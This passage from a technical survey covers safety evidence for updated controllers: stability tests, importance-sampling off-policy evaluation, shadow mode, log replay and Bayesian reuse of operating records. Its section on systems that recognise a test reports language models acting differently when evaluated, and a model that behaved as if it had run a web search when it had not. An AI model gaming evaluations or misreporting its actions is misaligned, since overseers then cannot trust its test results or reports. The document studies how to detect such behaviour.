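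### Closeness to a loop that already works

They don't have to measure it at every frequency. The distance of $T$ from 1 is

$$|T - 1| = |K_{\text{new}} - K_{\text{old}}| \times \left|\frac{P}{1 + K_{\text{old}}P}\right|$$

While this distance is below 1, $T$ cannot encircle zero. A small change of controller keeps the distance below 1 over most of the frequency range, so it requires less measurement than a large change. If the distance is below 1 at all frequencies, the replacement is stable and the engineers don't need the timing information.

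The two vans with identical logs both have a steering gain of 0.5, and an update would lower it to 0.2, which is safe for van A but not for van B. The last factor in the formula is how much a van amplifies a signal added to its steering under its old gain. These vans respond most strongly to a constant signal, so the operator can measure this by adding a steady steering correction of 1 cm and seeing where each van settles. Van A moves 1.6 cm to the side and van B moves 4 cm. The gain changes by 0.3, so the largest distance is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 for van A and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for van B. The operator can approve the update for van A but has to withhold it from van B.

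A new gain may be safe even if its distance is above 1. For example, raising van A's gain to 1.2 gives a distance of 1.12, but the van would correct almost the whole error in a single step. To approve that change, the operator would also have to measure the timing of the response.

In their simulation, Dehghani and colleagues then tested a second replacement, which passed the sign test. The distance was below 1 at all frequencies above 0.69 radians a second, and at that frequency $T$ had turned by only 37 degrees, so they could certify the controller as stable. In a similar example from the 2009 paper, measurement errors of up to about 40% in size and 30 degrees in angle would not have changed the conclusion. Dehghani, Anderson and colleagues extend the method to plants with several inputs and outputs in *Verifying stabilizing controllers via closed-loop noisy data*.

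Unlike the original fictitious-reference test, these tests can certify a controller, but they assume much more. The plant must be linear and unchanging. The operator must know the formulas of both controllers and roughly the frequency above which the response fades, because the measurements stop there. The operator also has to inject a signal, so an ordinary log may not be enough. The result covers only a replacement that stays fixed, so if the new controller keeps learning, each further change needs its own test, starting from a fresh measurement.

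### What noise and short records cost

Brief disturbances don't affect the sign test once they have died away, but a steady one can reverse the result. Suppose a constant push of −0.7 acts on the plant in the counterexample. With a command of 1, $y$ settles at 1.3 and $u$ at −0.6, so the fictitious command for the bad gain becomes 1.3 − 0.6/0.5, or +0.1, and the bad gain passes. The engineers can correct for this by repeating the measurement with a command of 0 and subtracting it from the first. This brings the fictitious command back to −2, but only if the push is the same both times.

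Random noise makes any such test more cautious. If gusts mean that van A's sideways shift could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.0 cm, the operator has to assume 2.0 cm, and the largest gain change that the closeness test can approve falls from 0.625 to 0.5. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as much data. *Data-driven controller validation (2009)* describes the same trade-off for another stability test. A controller that passes that test is guaranteed to stabilise the plant if the record is infinite, but with a finite, noisy record the test can only estimate whether the stability condition holds. Two settings let engineers choose how many good controllers to reject to avoid approving a bad one.

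### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often start from the set of all plants that could have produced the data. The method in *Data-driven stabilization of polynomial systems using density functions (2025)* accepts a proposed controller only if a single Lyapunov function proves stability for every plant compatible with the data and prior knowledge. The plants can be nonlinear, but their equations must be polynomial.

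This standard is hard to meet with a poor log. The still-air log fits every van with $a - 0.5b = 0.5$, including those with $b$ above 1.67, which would be unstable at a gain of 0.2. The operator would therefore have to withhold the update even from van A, where it is safe. If the designers could show from the steering geometry that $b$ is at most 1.5, the update would pass.

Vaguer knowledge may not help. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability (2025)* considers an assessor who knows only that a linear plant is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer it to any state. The paper proves that, when the data are exact, a controller that stabilises every controllable plant compatible with the data also stabilises the compatible plants that are uncontrollable. Knowing that the plant is controllable therefore doesn't allow the assessor to accept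 any additional controllers.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees (2026)* presents a method for learning a model of a nonlinear plant from data recorded while an existing controller keeps the loop stable. Engineers would still have to check the new controller against that model.

*UQ-ACE* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2026) requires a new controller to be stable with high probability, rather than in every compatible plant. The method looks for the smallest change that makes a poorly performing controller meet its specifications. It uses logs from earlier controllers to generate 1,000 plausible models of the plant, and allows a trial of a new controller only if it is stable in at least 97% of them. Data from each trial then improve the models. If the logs omit the controller settings, as factory archives often do, the method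 first estimates them from the recorded signals, which requires sufficiently varied data.

The tests used a simulated industrial compressor and ran 100 searches from each of three starting controllers. Without the stability check, the searches tried an average of between 0.2 and 0.4 unstable controllers. With it, they tried none in about 6,000 trials and needed about a third fewer trials to find a good controller.

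The 97% threshold is less strict than it sounds. If each of 20 trials in a search had a 3% chance of instability, the chance of at least one unstable trial would be 46%. The compressor results were far better than that, but they come from a single simulated plant, and the method checks stability only near one operating point.

The probability of stability also depends on the prior. Guerrero and colleagues assessed one proposed controller with two standard priors, both of which assume that a few simple terms describe the plant. With the same data, one prior gave a 60% probability of stability and the other gave 23%. Both are well below the 97% threshold, so the method would have rejected this controller with either prior. For a controller closer to the threshold, the choice of prior could determine whether it is tried.

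## Estimating a new controller's performance from logs and silent running

A controller can be stable and still drive badly, for example by pulling out into gaps that are too small. Before an update takes over, the operator also wants to know how often it would cause hard braking or a collision. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from logs recorded under the old controller. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

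### Weighting the old runs

Suppose the van is waiting to turn across traffic and a borderline gap appears. The old controller takes 20% of such gaps, and the update would take 50%. In 1,000 recorded turns, another driver had to brake hard eight times.

| Old controller's action | Turns | Hard braking | Weight of each turn | Weighted hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the gap | 200 | 4 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 10 |
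| Waited | 800 | 4 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 2.5 |

Each turn's weight is the update's probability of taking the same action divided by the current controller's. The weighted total is 12.5 in 1,000, so the update would cause hard braking on about 1.25% of turns, compared with 0.8% now.

This technique is called importance sampling. When a run contains several decisions, the weights multiply. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, use this form, which for $n$ runs of $T$ decisions gives the estimate

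$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $R_i$ is the result of run $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The probabilities of how other traffic responds cancel out of the formula, because traffic responds to the van's action in the same way whichever controller chose it. The operator therefore needs only each controller's action probabilities and doesn't need a model of the plant.

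### What a million runs are worth

A few runs with large weights can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted runs would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The weights average 1, so the effective sample size is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. For the 1,000 turns, the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625², or about 1.56, so the effective sample size is 640.

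Long runs are much worse because the weights of their decisions are multiplied together. If the update took about 33% of borderline gaps instead of 20%, the mean squared weight would be only 1.1 per decision. But if the decisions are independent, a run of n decisions has a mean squared weight of 1.1^n.

| Decisions per run | Mean squared weight | What a million runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
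| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 73 |
| 150 | 1.6 million | Less than 1 |

At one decision a second, 100 decisions take less than two minutes. Seventy-three ordinary runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about 4% per run.

Researchers call this the curse of horizon, and it may not be visible in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports estimates of the variance of the weights from 100,000 simulated runs. The estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance cannot fall as steps are added. The runs with the largest weights were so rare that the sample contained none of them. An effective sample size calculated from the log can be too high for the same reason.

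### Actions the old controller never took

Importance sampling also requires overlap, meaning the old controller must sometimes have taken every action the new one might take. Suppose the old controller always waited, and hard braking followed 0.5% of the time. Every recorded turn has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate for the update is 0.25%. The true figure is still 1.25%, but the estimate leaves out the half of the update's turns that would go into gaps the old controller never tried.

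Thomas and colleagues prove that actions missing from the logs can only make the estimate too low. This error is safe when the score counts something good, such as trips without an accident, because the new controller looks worse than it is. When the score counts harm, the same error makes the controller look safer than it is.

The average weight can reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5. But many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that this adds some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. In the example, dividing by the sum hides the low average weight and gives an estimate of 0.5%, which is the old controller's rate.

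Many controllers always respond to the same input in the same way. If a van always steers by −0.5 times its error, it never takes the action that a gain of 0.45 would choose unless the error is zero. Every weight is then zero, so this method can't produce an estimate from the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the coverage term in the method's guarantees can become infinite when the old controller lacks randomness. Randomness doesn't remove the curse of horizon, though. If the old controller chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and the new one doesn't choose randomly, only about one run in a million matches the new controller for 20 decisions.

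Engineers can deliberately randomise some of the controller's actions, as they do with a probing signal. On public roads they can randomise only among actions they already consider acceptable, so the log still contains no data on what happens when an update does something they would not have allowed.

### Bounds and their price

An estimate also needs a margin of error before anyone can base a release on it. Thomas and colleagues compared several ways of calculating one on 100,000 runs of a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Each run had 20 decisions. The average weighted result was 0.191 and the largest was 316, but in theory a single run could have produced more than a billion. The Hoeffding bound, a textbook method, depends on that theoretical maximum. With it, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true score, which lies between 0 and 1,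 was above −5.8 million.

The paper's own method caps each weighted result, at about 100 in this case. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The method gave a lower bound of 0.154. It uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound, because choosing the cap from the same data would invalidate the bound.

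They also tested the method on a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, built from real data. A new advertising policy raised average clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086. The method needed data from two million simulated visitors to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was any better.

Collisions are far rarer than clicks. If the score is the share of trips without a collision, the method deducts at least

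$$\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

from the average, where $c$ is the cap and $1-\delta$ the confidence. With a cap of 100 and a million trips, the deduction is about 0.0009, so even a perfect log could hardly show a collision rate below one in 1,200 trips. For the controller that actually drove the million trips, the $3/n$ bound is one in 333,000.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concluded that the method needs too much data for fields such as robotics. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extended an estimator that combines the weights with a model. The model predicts the result, and the weighted data correct its errors. The mean squared errors of the resulting estimates were often orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods. But the data can't correct the model's predictions for situations missing from the log.

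### The method in 2025 and 2026

One way to avoid multiplying the weights is to compare how often each controller reaches a situation, instead of comparing whole histories. If two vans arrive at the same junction at the same speed in the same traffic, it doesn't matter how they got there. Marginalised importance sampling therefore uses the weight

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

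where $d(s,a)$ is how often a controller meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$. The analyst has to estimate the frequencies for the new controller from the old log. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that the old log must still contain every combination the new controller can reach, and that the estimate is imprecise when those combinations are rare.

The shortcut also requires the recorded situation to include everything that affects what happens next. A learning controller makes this harder, because its actions depend on its history. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs cases of this kind in which only a small share of the recorded runs are informative, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how many informative runs the log contains. Logging $\hat b$ at every stop should help with the delivery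 van, since that number holds everything its controller has learned about the brakes.

Medicine has the same difficulty, because doctors' records show only the outcomes of the treatments they chose. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) used the records of 500 patients to test a language model that recommends treatments. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. They also used an estimator that learns to predict outcomes, to which the effective sample size does not directly apply. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), the records of 44,894 stroke patients had an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21% of the total. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%.

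The results are much better when someone has randomised the actions with known probabilities. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) used data from a randomised trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. No weight exceeded 2.375, and the effective sample size for the selected policy was 59% of the recorded decisions. Weighting individual decisions instead of whole histories helped.

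A doctor may also act on something the record leaves out, such as how frail a patient looks. If frail patients seldom receive a drug, the drug will seem to work better than it does. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the absence of such hidden influences as one of the method's standard assumptions. The assumption is reasonable for the van's software, because an operator can log all of its inputs, but not for a safety driver who takes over after seeing a ball roll between parked cars.

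### Running the candidate in silence

In shadow mode, the new controller runs on the van and receives live sensor data, but only the old controller's commands reach the brakes and steering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this step after simulator tests and before a limited release.

Shadow mode lets engineers read each of the candidate's decisions directly, so they don't need overlap to see what it would decide. It can also cover long distances. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that testing its technology this way in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars let it use billions of miles of driving data.

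However, the log does not show what would have happened if the candidate's decisions had been carried out. Van B, for example, becomes unstable if an update lowers its steering gain from 0.5 to 0.2. In shadow mode, the update would propose a 2 cm correction for a 10 cm error, while the old controller makes a 5 cm correction. The old controller then halves the error, and the update receives this smaller error at the next step. Throughout the trial, the update seems only to steer more gently, although its errors would grow by 10% at every step if it were in control. When the two controllers disagree, engineers also have to decide which was right, which is the same labelling problem they face when a monitor blocks an action.

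*Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* calls this the "open loop problem". Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, tries to reduce it by letting a virtual car follow the candidate's decisions while the real car follows its driver. The two soon separate. For example, if the real car brakes for a cyclist at 3 m/s² and the candidate would have kept its speed, the virtual car is 1.5 metres ahead after one second and 6 metres ahead after two. The sensors are still on the real car, so Wang converts the positions of the objects they detect to the virtual car's point of view. This conversion can't reveal a pedestrian whom only the virtual car could have seen. Wang also treats how long each virtual car runs and how often a new one starts as key settings.

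Shadow mode gives better evidence when the outcome doesn't depend on the candidate's action. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022 it produced a list of 100 people, while officials kept distributing rental assistance as before. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. This tested the predictions on live data, but it didn't show whether assistance would have kept those 22 people in their homes. The researchers planned a randomised trial to test that.

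A monitor that only raises alarms is also a good candidate for silent running. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one that checks the output of a live system of AI agents. On its first silent run, it raised a false alarm about star ratings that were legitimately repetitive, and the error would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. If those days count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with a false alarm is about 11%. They are evidence about missed problems only if something went wrong that the monitor should have caught.

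Live conditions can expose faults that isolated tests miss. In an experiment on upgrades to AI components, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that sandbox tests caught 60% of the detected faults and shadow running caught the other 40%. Sandbox tests missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing.

### Replaying the log with traffic that reacts

Engineers can also let the candidate act in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. In the simplest version, everyone else follows their recorded path whatever the candidate does. Suppose the van was driving at 10 m/s with a car 8 metres behind it, and the old controller didn't brake. If the candidate brakes at 6 m/s², the recorded car drives into the van. Waymo's engineers had to correct for this kind of false collision when they simulated takeovers.

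*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measured this effect. When the test vehicle departed from the log, plain replay produced many collisions, and learned models of other drivers greatly reduced them. But the outcome then depends on the driver model. If the simulated driver behind the van also brakes at 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.7 seconds leaves one metre to spare and a reaction time of 0.9 seconds causes a collision. The predicted collision rate therefore depends on how many simulated drivers take more than 0.8 seconds to react.

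A model that imitates recorded traffic well may still react badly to something new. In *ReactSim-Bench*, one model matched the recorded paths less closely than another but had fewer collisions with the test vehicle. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that a common rule-based model of drivers reacted late in complex traffic, so it hit the test vehicle more often. The appearance of the simulated cars also matters if the candidate works from camera images. *RECAST* (2026) changed only how the simulator drew other vehicles, and the safety results changed.

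When Waymo reconstructed takeovers in simulation, more than 99.9% led to no contact. The remaining cases still added considerably to the real record of contacts, as these counts from Schwall and colleagues show.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated only |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| All other types | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The safety drivers had been preventing most other kinds of collision, so the actual contacts alone make rear-end collisions look like almost the only danger. Five of the eight most severe collisions, those in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed, happened only in simulation. Each simulation was so short that an error in the model of human reactions had little time to grow.

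The engineers could have replayed the same takeovers with their latest software, but chose not to publish such results. They had already used the takeovers to improve it, so its score on them could have been misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers replaying the work of software agents, recommends setting aside a later part of the log that nobody uses during development. It also warns that a replay includes only the work the old system accepted, so if the old controller refused deliveries in snow, the replay will have none.

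Aviation engineers have long used similar methods. TCAS II warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested a revised version on more than eight million simulated encounters between two aircraft, derived from recorded tracks in US airspace. A simulation in which every pilot obeyed would make the system look safer than it is, and one of the main goals was to study encounters in which one pilot ignores the instruction.

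### Systems that recognise a test

Operational data have an advantage over designed tests if a system behaves differently when it can recognise a test. A van that learns on a test track could come to drive more cautiously near dummies and painted markings than it does in town. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that language models' awareness of being evaluated had influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. A model may recognise a test from the task or from the software around it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates these two cues by running tasks from real use inside a test environment.

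In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded user traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million automatically de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut off each sampled conversation after a user's message, had the candidate model write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

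The replay needs no importance weights because the candidate writes its own replies. It also largely avoids the open loop problem, since a checker can usually find the misbehaviour in the reply without knowing what the user did next. Replay is harder when replies depend on outside tools. The largest error was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, not to changes in what users asked.

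A separate trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees came closer to live conditions. In it, a language model imitated the tools' responses, and a judge compared the simulated sessions side by side with real ones. When the model had only basic information, its sessions passed for real 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. That is close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones.

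Replaying old conversations will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If a failure depends on a tool that the previous model didn't have, the old conversations may never trigger it.

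## How much evidence survives a change

Replays and silent runs help an operator decide whether to install an update. After installing it, the operator still has a long accident-free record, but most of it belongs to the old software. A simple argument for discarding that record is that statistical inference from it depends on a constant system and a constant operational profile, while an adaptive system changes its own behaviour and often the situations it meets. By this argument, its past operation is no evidence about the system now on the road.

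This conclusion is too strong. It would make the operator discard 10,000 trips without a collision even if an update only corrected a spelling mistake on the van's delivery screen. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, accept that trips before a change are not a sample of the process that follows it. But they point out that small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability, so the earlier trips are still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

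The argument also depends on what counts as the system. The van updates its brake estimate $\hat b$ at every stop by a fixed rule, and after about twenty stops little of the old value remains. If wet and dry spells keep alternating, the record covers the whole cycle. An assessor can then treat each change of weather as one demand, although this leaves far fewer demands. If 10,000 trips include 40 changes of weather and no collisions, the $3/n$ bound is 7.5% per change. This method doesn't work for a fleet that gets new software every week, because no version recurs.

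### Proven in use

Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they offer its good operating history as evidence that it is safe enough for a new application. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems and their software, accepts such a history only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues write that one could reasonably call this "Draconian". *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, says the user has to identify the exact version and build, the configuration, the interfaces and the options, together with the exposure, failures and demand profile behind the operating history. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, is slightly more lenient and also accepts a product whose definition and conditions of use are very nearly the same.

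The delivery van is no longer identical once $\hat b$ changes at its first stop. A fleet with weekly updates meets the condition for only one week at a time. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that the German national committee, which helps maintain IEC 61508, considered the standard's criteria inappropriate even for ordinary software.

*Proven In Use* (2019), a blog post on autonomous vehicles, warns that even when the software is identical, the new use must have sufficiently similar assumptions and operating conditions for earlier evidence to count. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which measured the rocket's motion, on Ariane 5. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites this as a famous case of wrongly believing that a new environment was no worse than the old one.

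### Winter evidence for a summer claim

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way between reusing a record in full and discarding it. In their example, a self-driving vehicle keeps the same software while the season in its city changes from winter to summer. They count demands in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. The assessor wants to show that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with three beliefs:

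- The winter failure rate is at most one in 10,000, with 80% confidence.
- The summer failure rate is at most one in 10,000, also with 80% confidence.
- The summer rate is no higher than the winter rate, with 90% confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then uses the least favourable prior that fits all three. The vehicle has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 84.4% confidence with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less. They leave changes to the software itself for future work.

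Their percentages are too high for a worst case, because the three beliefs also allow this prior, which has the form that Salako and colleagues derived for beliefs of this kind:

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

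With $\epsilon$ for one in 10,000, $p$ for one in 1,000, and $w$ winter and $s$ summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence after at least one winter scenario is

$$\frac{0.7\,(1-\epsilon)^{w+s}}{0.7\,(1-\epsilon)^{w+s}+0.1\,(1-p)^{s}+0.1\,(1-p)^{w+s}}$$

For 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives 83% without a winter record and 85% with 1,000 winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, which is similar to the published rate, but the benefit does not level off.

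| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 2,200 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 76% |
| 50,000 | 5% |

### When a longer record lowers confidence

The first winter success lowers confidence because it rules out a vehicle that always fails in winter, which under this prior was good in summer. After 50,000 winter scenarios, even a vehicle that fails once in 10,000 would almost certainly have failed. The best remaining explanation is a vehicle that never fails in winter, and under this prior that vehicle may be bad in summer.

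The same thing happens at the scale of a real fleet. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company has driven in City A and wants 95% confidence that its vehicle causes at most one death per 100 million miles in City B. It is already 90% confident that the rate in each city is a hundred times lower than that, and 95% confident that City B is no worse than City A. Without evidence from City A, it would need to drive 75.5 million miles in City B without a death. By their formula, 460 million death-free miles in City A reduce this to 17 million, but ten billion raise it to 112 million, which is more than the company would need with no evidence from City A.

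No sensible operator believes that a better winter record makes summer more dangerous. The fault is in the way the assessor stated the belief. "I am 90% confident that summer is no worse" allows all of the doubt to fall on the case in which winter was perfect. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, replace it with a stronger belief that they call unconditional improvement. Whatever the old failure rate was, the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no higher. Good news about the old system then leaves that 90% unchanged. As the old record grows, the worst-case confidence approaches

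$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^s}{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^s+0.1\,(1-p)^s}$$

With an enormous old record, the assessor's confidence in the new system can reach 90% with no new scenarios and 91.5% with 200. The 90% is the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement, and only new operation can raise the total above it. If a regulator asked for 90%, the operator could in theory skip testing the new version.

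### Grounds for a claim of improvement

Everything now depends on whether the assessor can justify the stronger belief. The table draws on cases that Salako and colleagues discuss.

| Why the new situation should be no worse | How this could be wrong | Does it hold however safe the old situation was? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers built a replacement with better methods | It may be an unusually poor product of good methods, or the old system an unusually good product of worse ones | No |
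| Engineers removed known faults | A repair may introduce a worse fault | Yes |
| Engineers added an independent safety monitor | In rare cases, added protection causes failures | Yes |
| The old conditions deliberately included more of the situations the system handles badly | Engineers may have misjudged which situations those are | Yes |
| An off-the-shelf product moves to conditions with fewer difficult inputs | It may still prove less reliable there, possibly much less | No |

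Retraining a controller on new data fits none of these rows well, because it may remove some errors and add others, and nobody can list which. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a company may also change a vehicle to improve its performance, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. The method therefore suits a repaired sensor driver or an extra brake monitor much better than a new set of network weights.

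Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the probability distribution for an old system's failure rate as the prior for its replacement is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better and the choice therefore seems cautious. In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the new one then handles 100,000 demands without a failure. Reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, but the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000, almost three times as high. The old system may have been bad, and the new one better by just enough to get through the tests. Reusing the distribution excludes this possibility because it amounts to assuming that the successor to a bad system is equally bad and that the tests would have exposed it.

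### When updates outrun the evidence

Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and gets new software every Monday. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a system matches human drivers, which would take this fleet 55 weeks. But each version drives only five million miles before it is replaced. The $3/n$ bound on one version's death rate is 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate, and it is no better after ten years of weekly updates than after the first week.

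To use the older miles, the operator needs a "no worse" claim for every update in between. If each update has a 99% chance of making nothing worse, and the updates are independent, the chance that none of the year's 52 updates did any harm is

$$0.99^{52} \approx 59\%$$

This understates the case for the current version, since a later update may have repaired what an earlier one broke. Still, it shows how quickly confidence falls over a series of updates, even when the claim for each one is good. To be 90% confident in the whole year, the operator needs about 99.8% confidence in each update. A track record could justify that only if at most one update in 500 made the vehicle worse. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,500 updates without a bad one, or 29 years of weekly updates. The operator would also have to know that each of those updates was harmless, and the original problem was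 how to know that about a single update.

Fewer, larger updates would give each version more miles, but each update would change more at once, so 99% confidence in it would be harder to justify. An operator can instead send an update to a tenth of the fleet first. Half a million miles in a week is plenty to detect a doubling of near misses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend this kind of staged roll-out when a company lacks practicable controls for changes to machine-learning components. The recommendation appears in their templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

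### Improvement claims that rest on indirect signals

In practice, a company concludes that an update is no worse from indirect signals such as near misses, simulated collisions and disagreements in shadow mode. Suppose that 90% of its updates are harmless before any checks, and that 95% of the harmless ones pass the checks. If 30% of the harmful ones also pass, then an update that has passed is harmless with a probability of

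$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.30} \approx 97\%$$

If 80% of harmful updates pass, the figure is only 91%. The company can easily measure how often its updates pass, but accidents are too rare to show which updates were harmful and how often those pass. To estimate the pass rate for harmful updates, it would have to try the checks on faults that its engineers introduce on purpose, as with a monitor's miss rate. If the company also trained the controller on the near-miss measure it uses as a check, a harmful update may be as likely to pass as a harmless one, in which case the checks add nothing to the original 90%.

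The 90% in the winter and summer example also rests on an indirect signal. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on the share of driving made up of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. Suppose the vehicle fails in five of every 10,000 adverse scenarios and in 0.5 of every 10,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate then falls from 1.13 per 10,000 in winter to 0.91 in summer. But ordinary summer traffic may include more cyclists, which could raise the failure rate in ordinary scenarios. If that rate rises to 0.8 per 10,000, the overall summer rate is 1.18, higher than in winter despite the smaller share of adverse scenarios. For their own case of deliberately difficult conditions, Salako and colleagues therefore require the demands within each type to have the same distribution before and after the change.

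The assessor also must not count the same data twice. If 200 quiet summer scenarios are the reason for believing that summer is no worse, they can't also be the 200 new scenarios in the formula. Salako and colleagues insist that the beliefs must come from prior evidence alone, and they call it unethical and dangerous to choose the form of belief that gives the best result.

### Limits on what can change

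An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping part of the system fixed and making the safety claim about that part. When a system changes too often for a company's review process, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest defining allowed regions for the parameters and monitoring performance continually.

The limiter on the van's brake estimate guarantees a stopping distance as long as the brakes' true value stays above 0.07, and it is a few lines of code that no update needs to touch. The evidence about the brakes also remains valid after every update, because a given pressure produces the same deceleration whichever version of the software applied it. A million logged stops under fifty versions can all count as evidence that the true value stays above 0.07. The same stops are much weaker evidence about when the newest version brakes, so the record has to be sorted by what it is evidence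 about.

For a neural network with thousands of weights, nobody knows which region of weights is safe. Engineers can limit its actions instead, with a verified fallback that takes over at a boundary. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. At least every $T$ seconds, a learned controller chooses whether to accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$. A program called a shield allows a train at speed $v$ to accelerate only if the distance left is at least

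$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}$$

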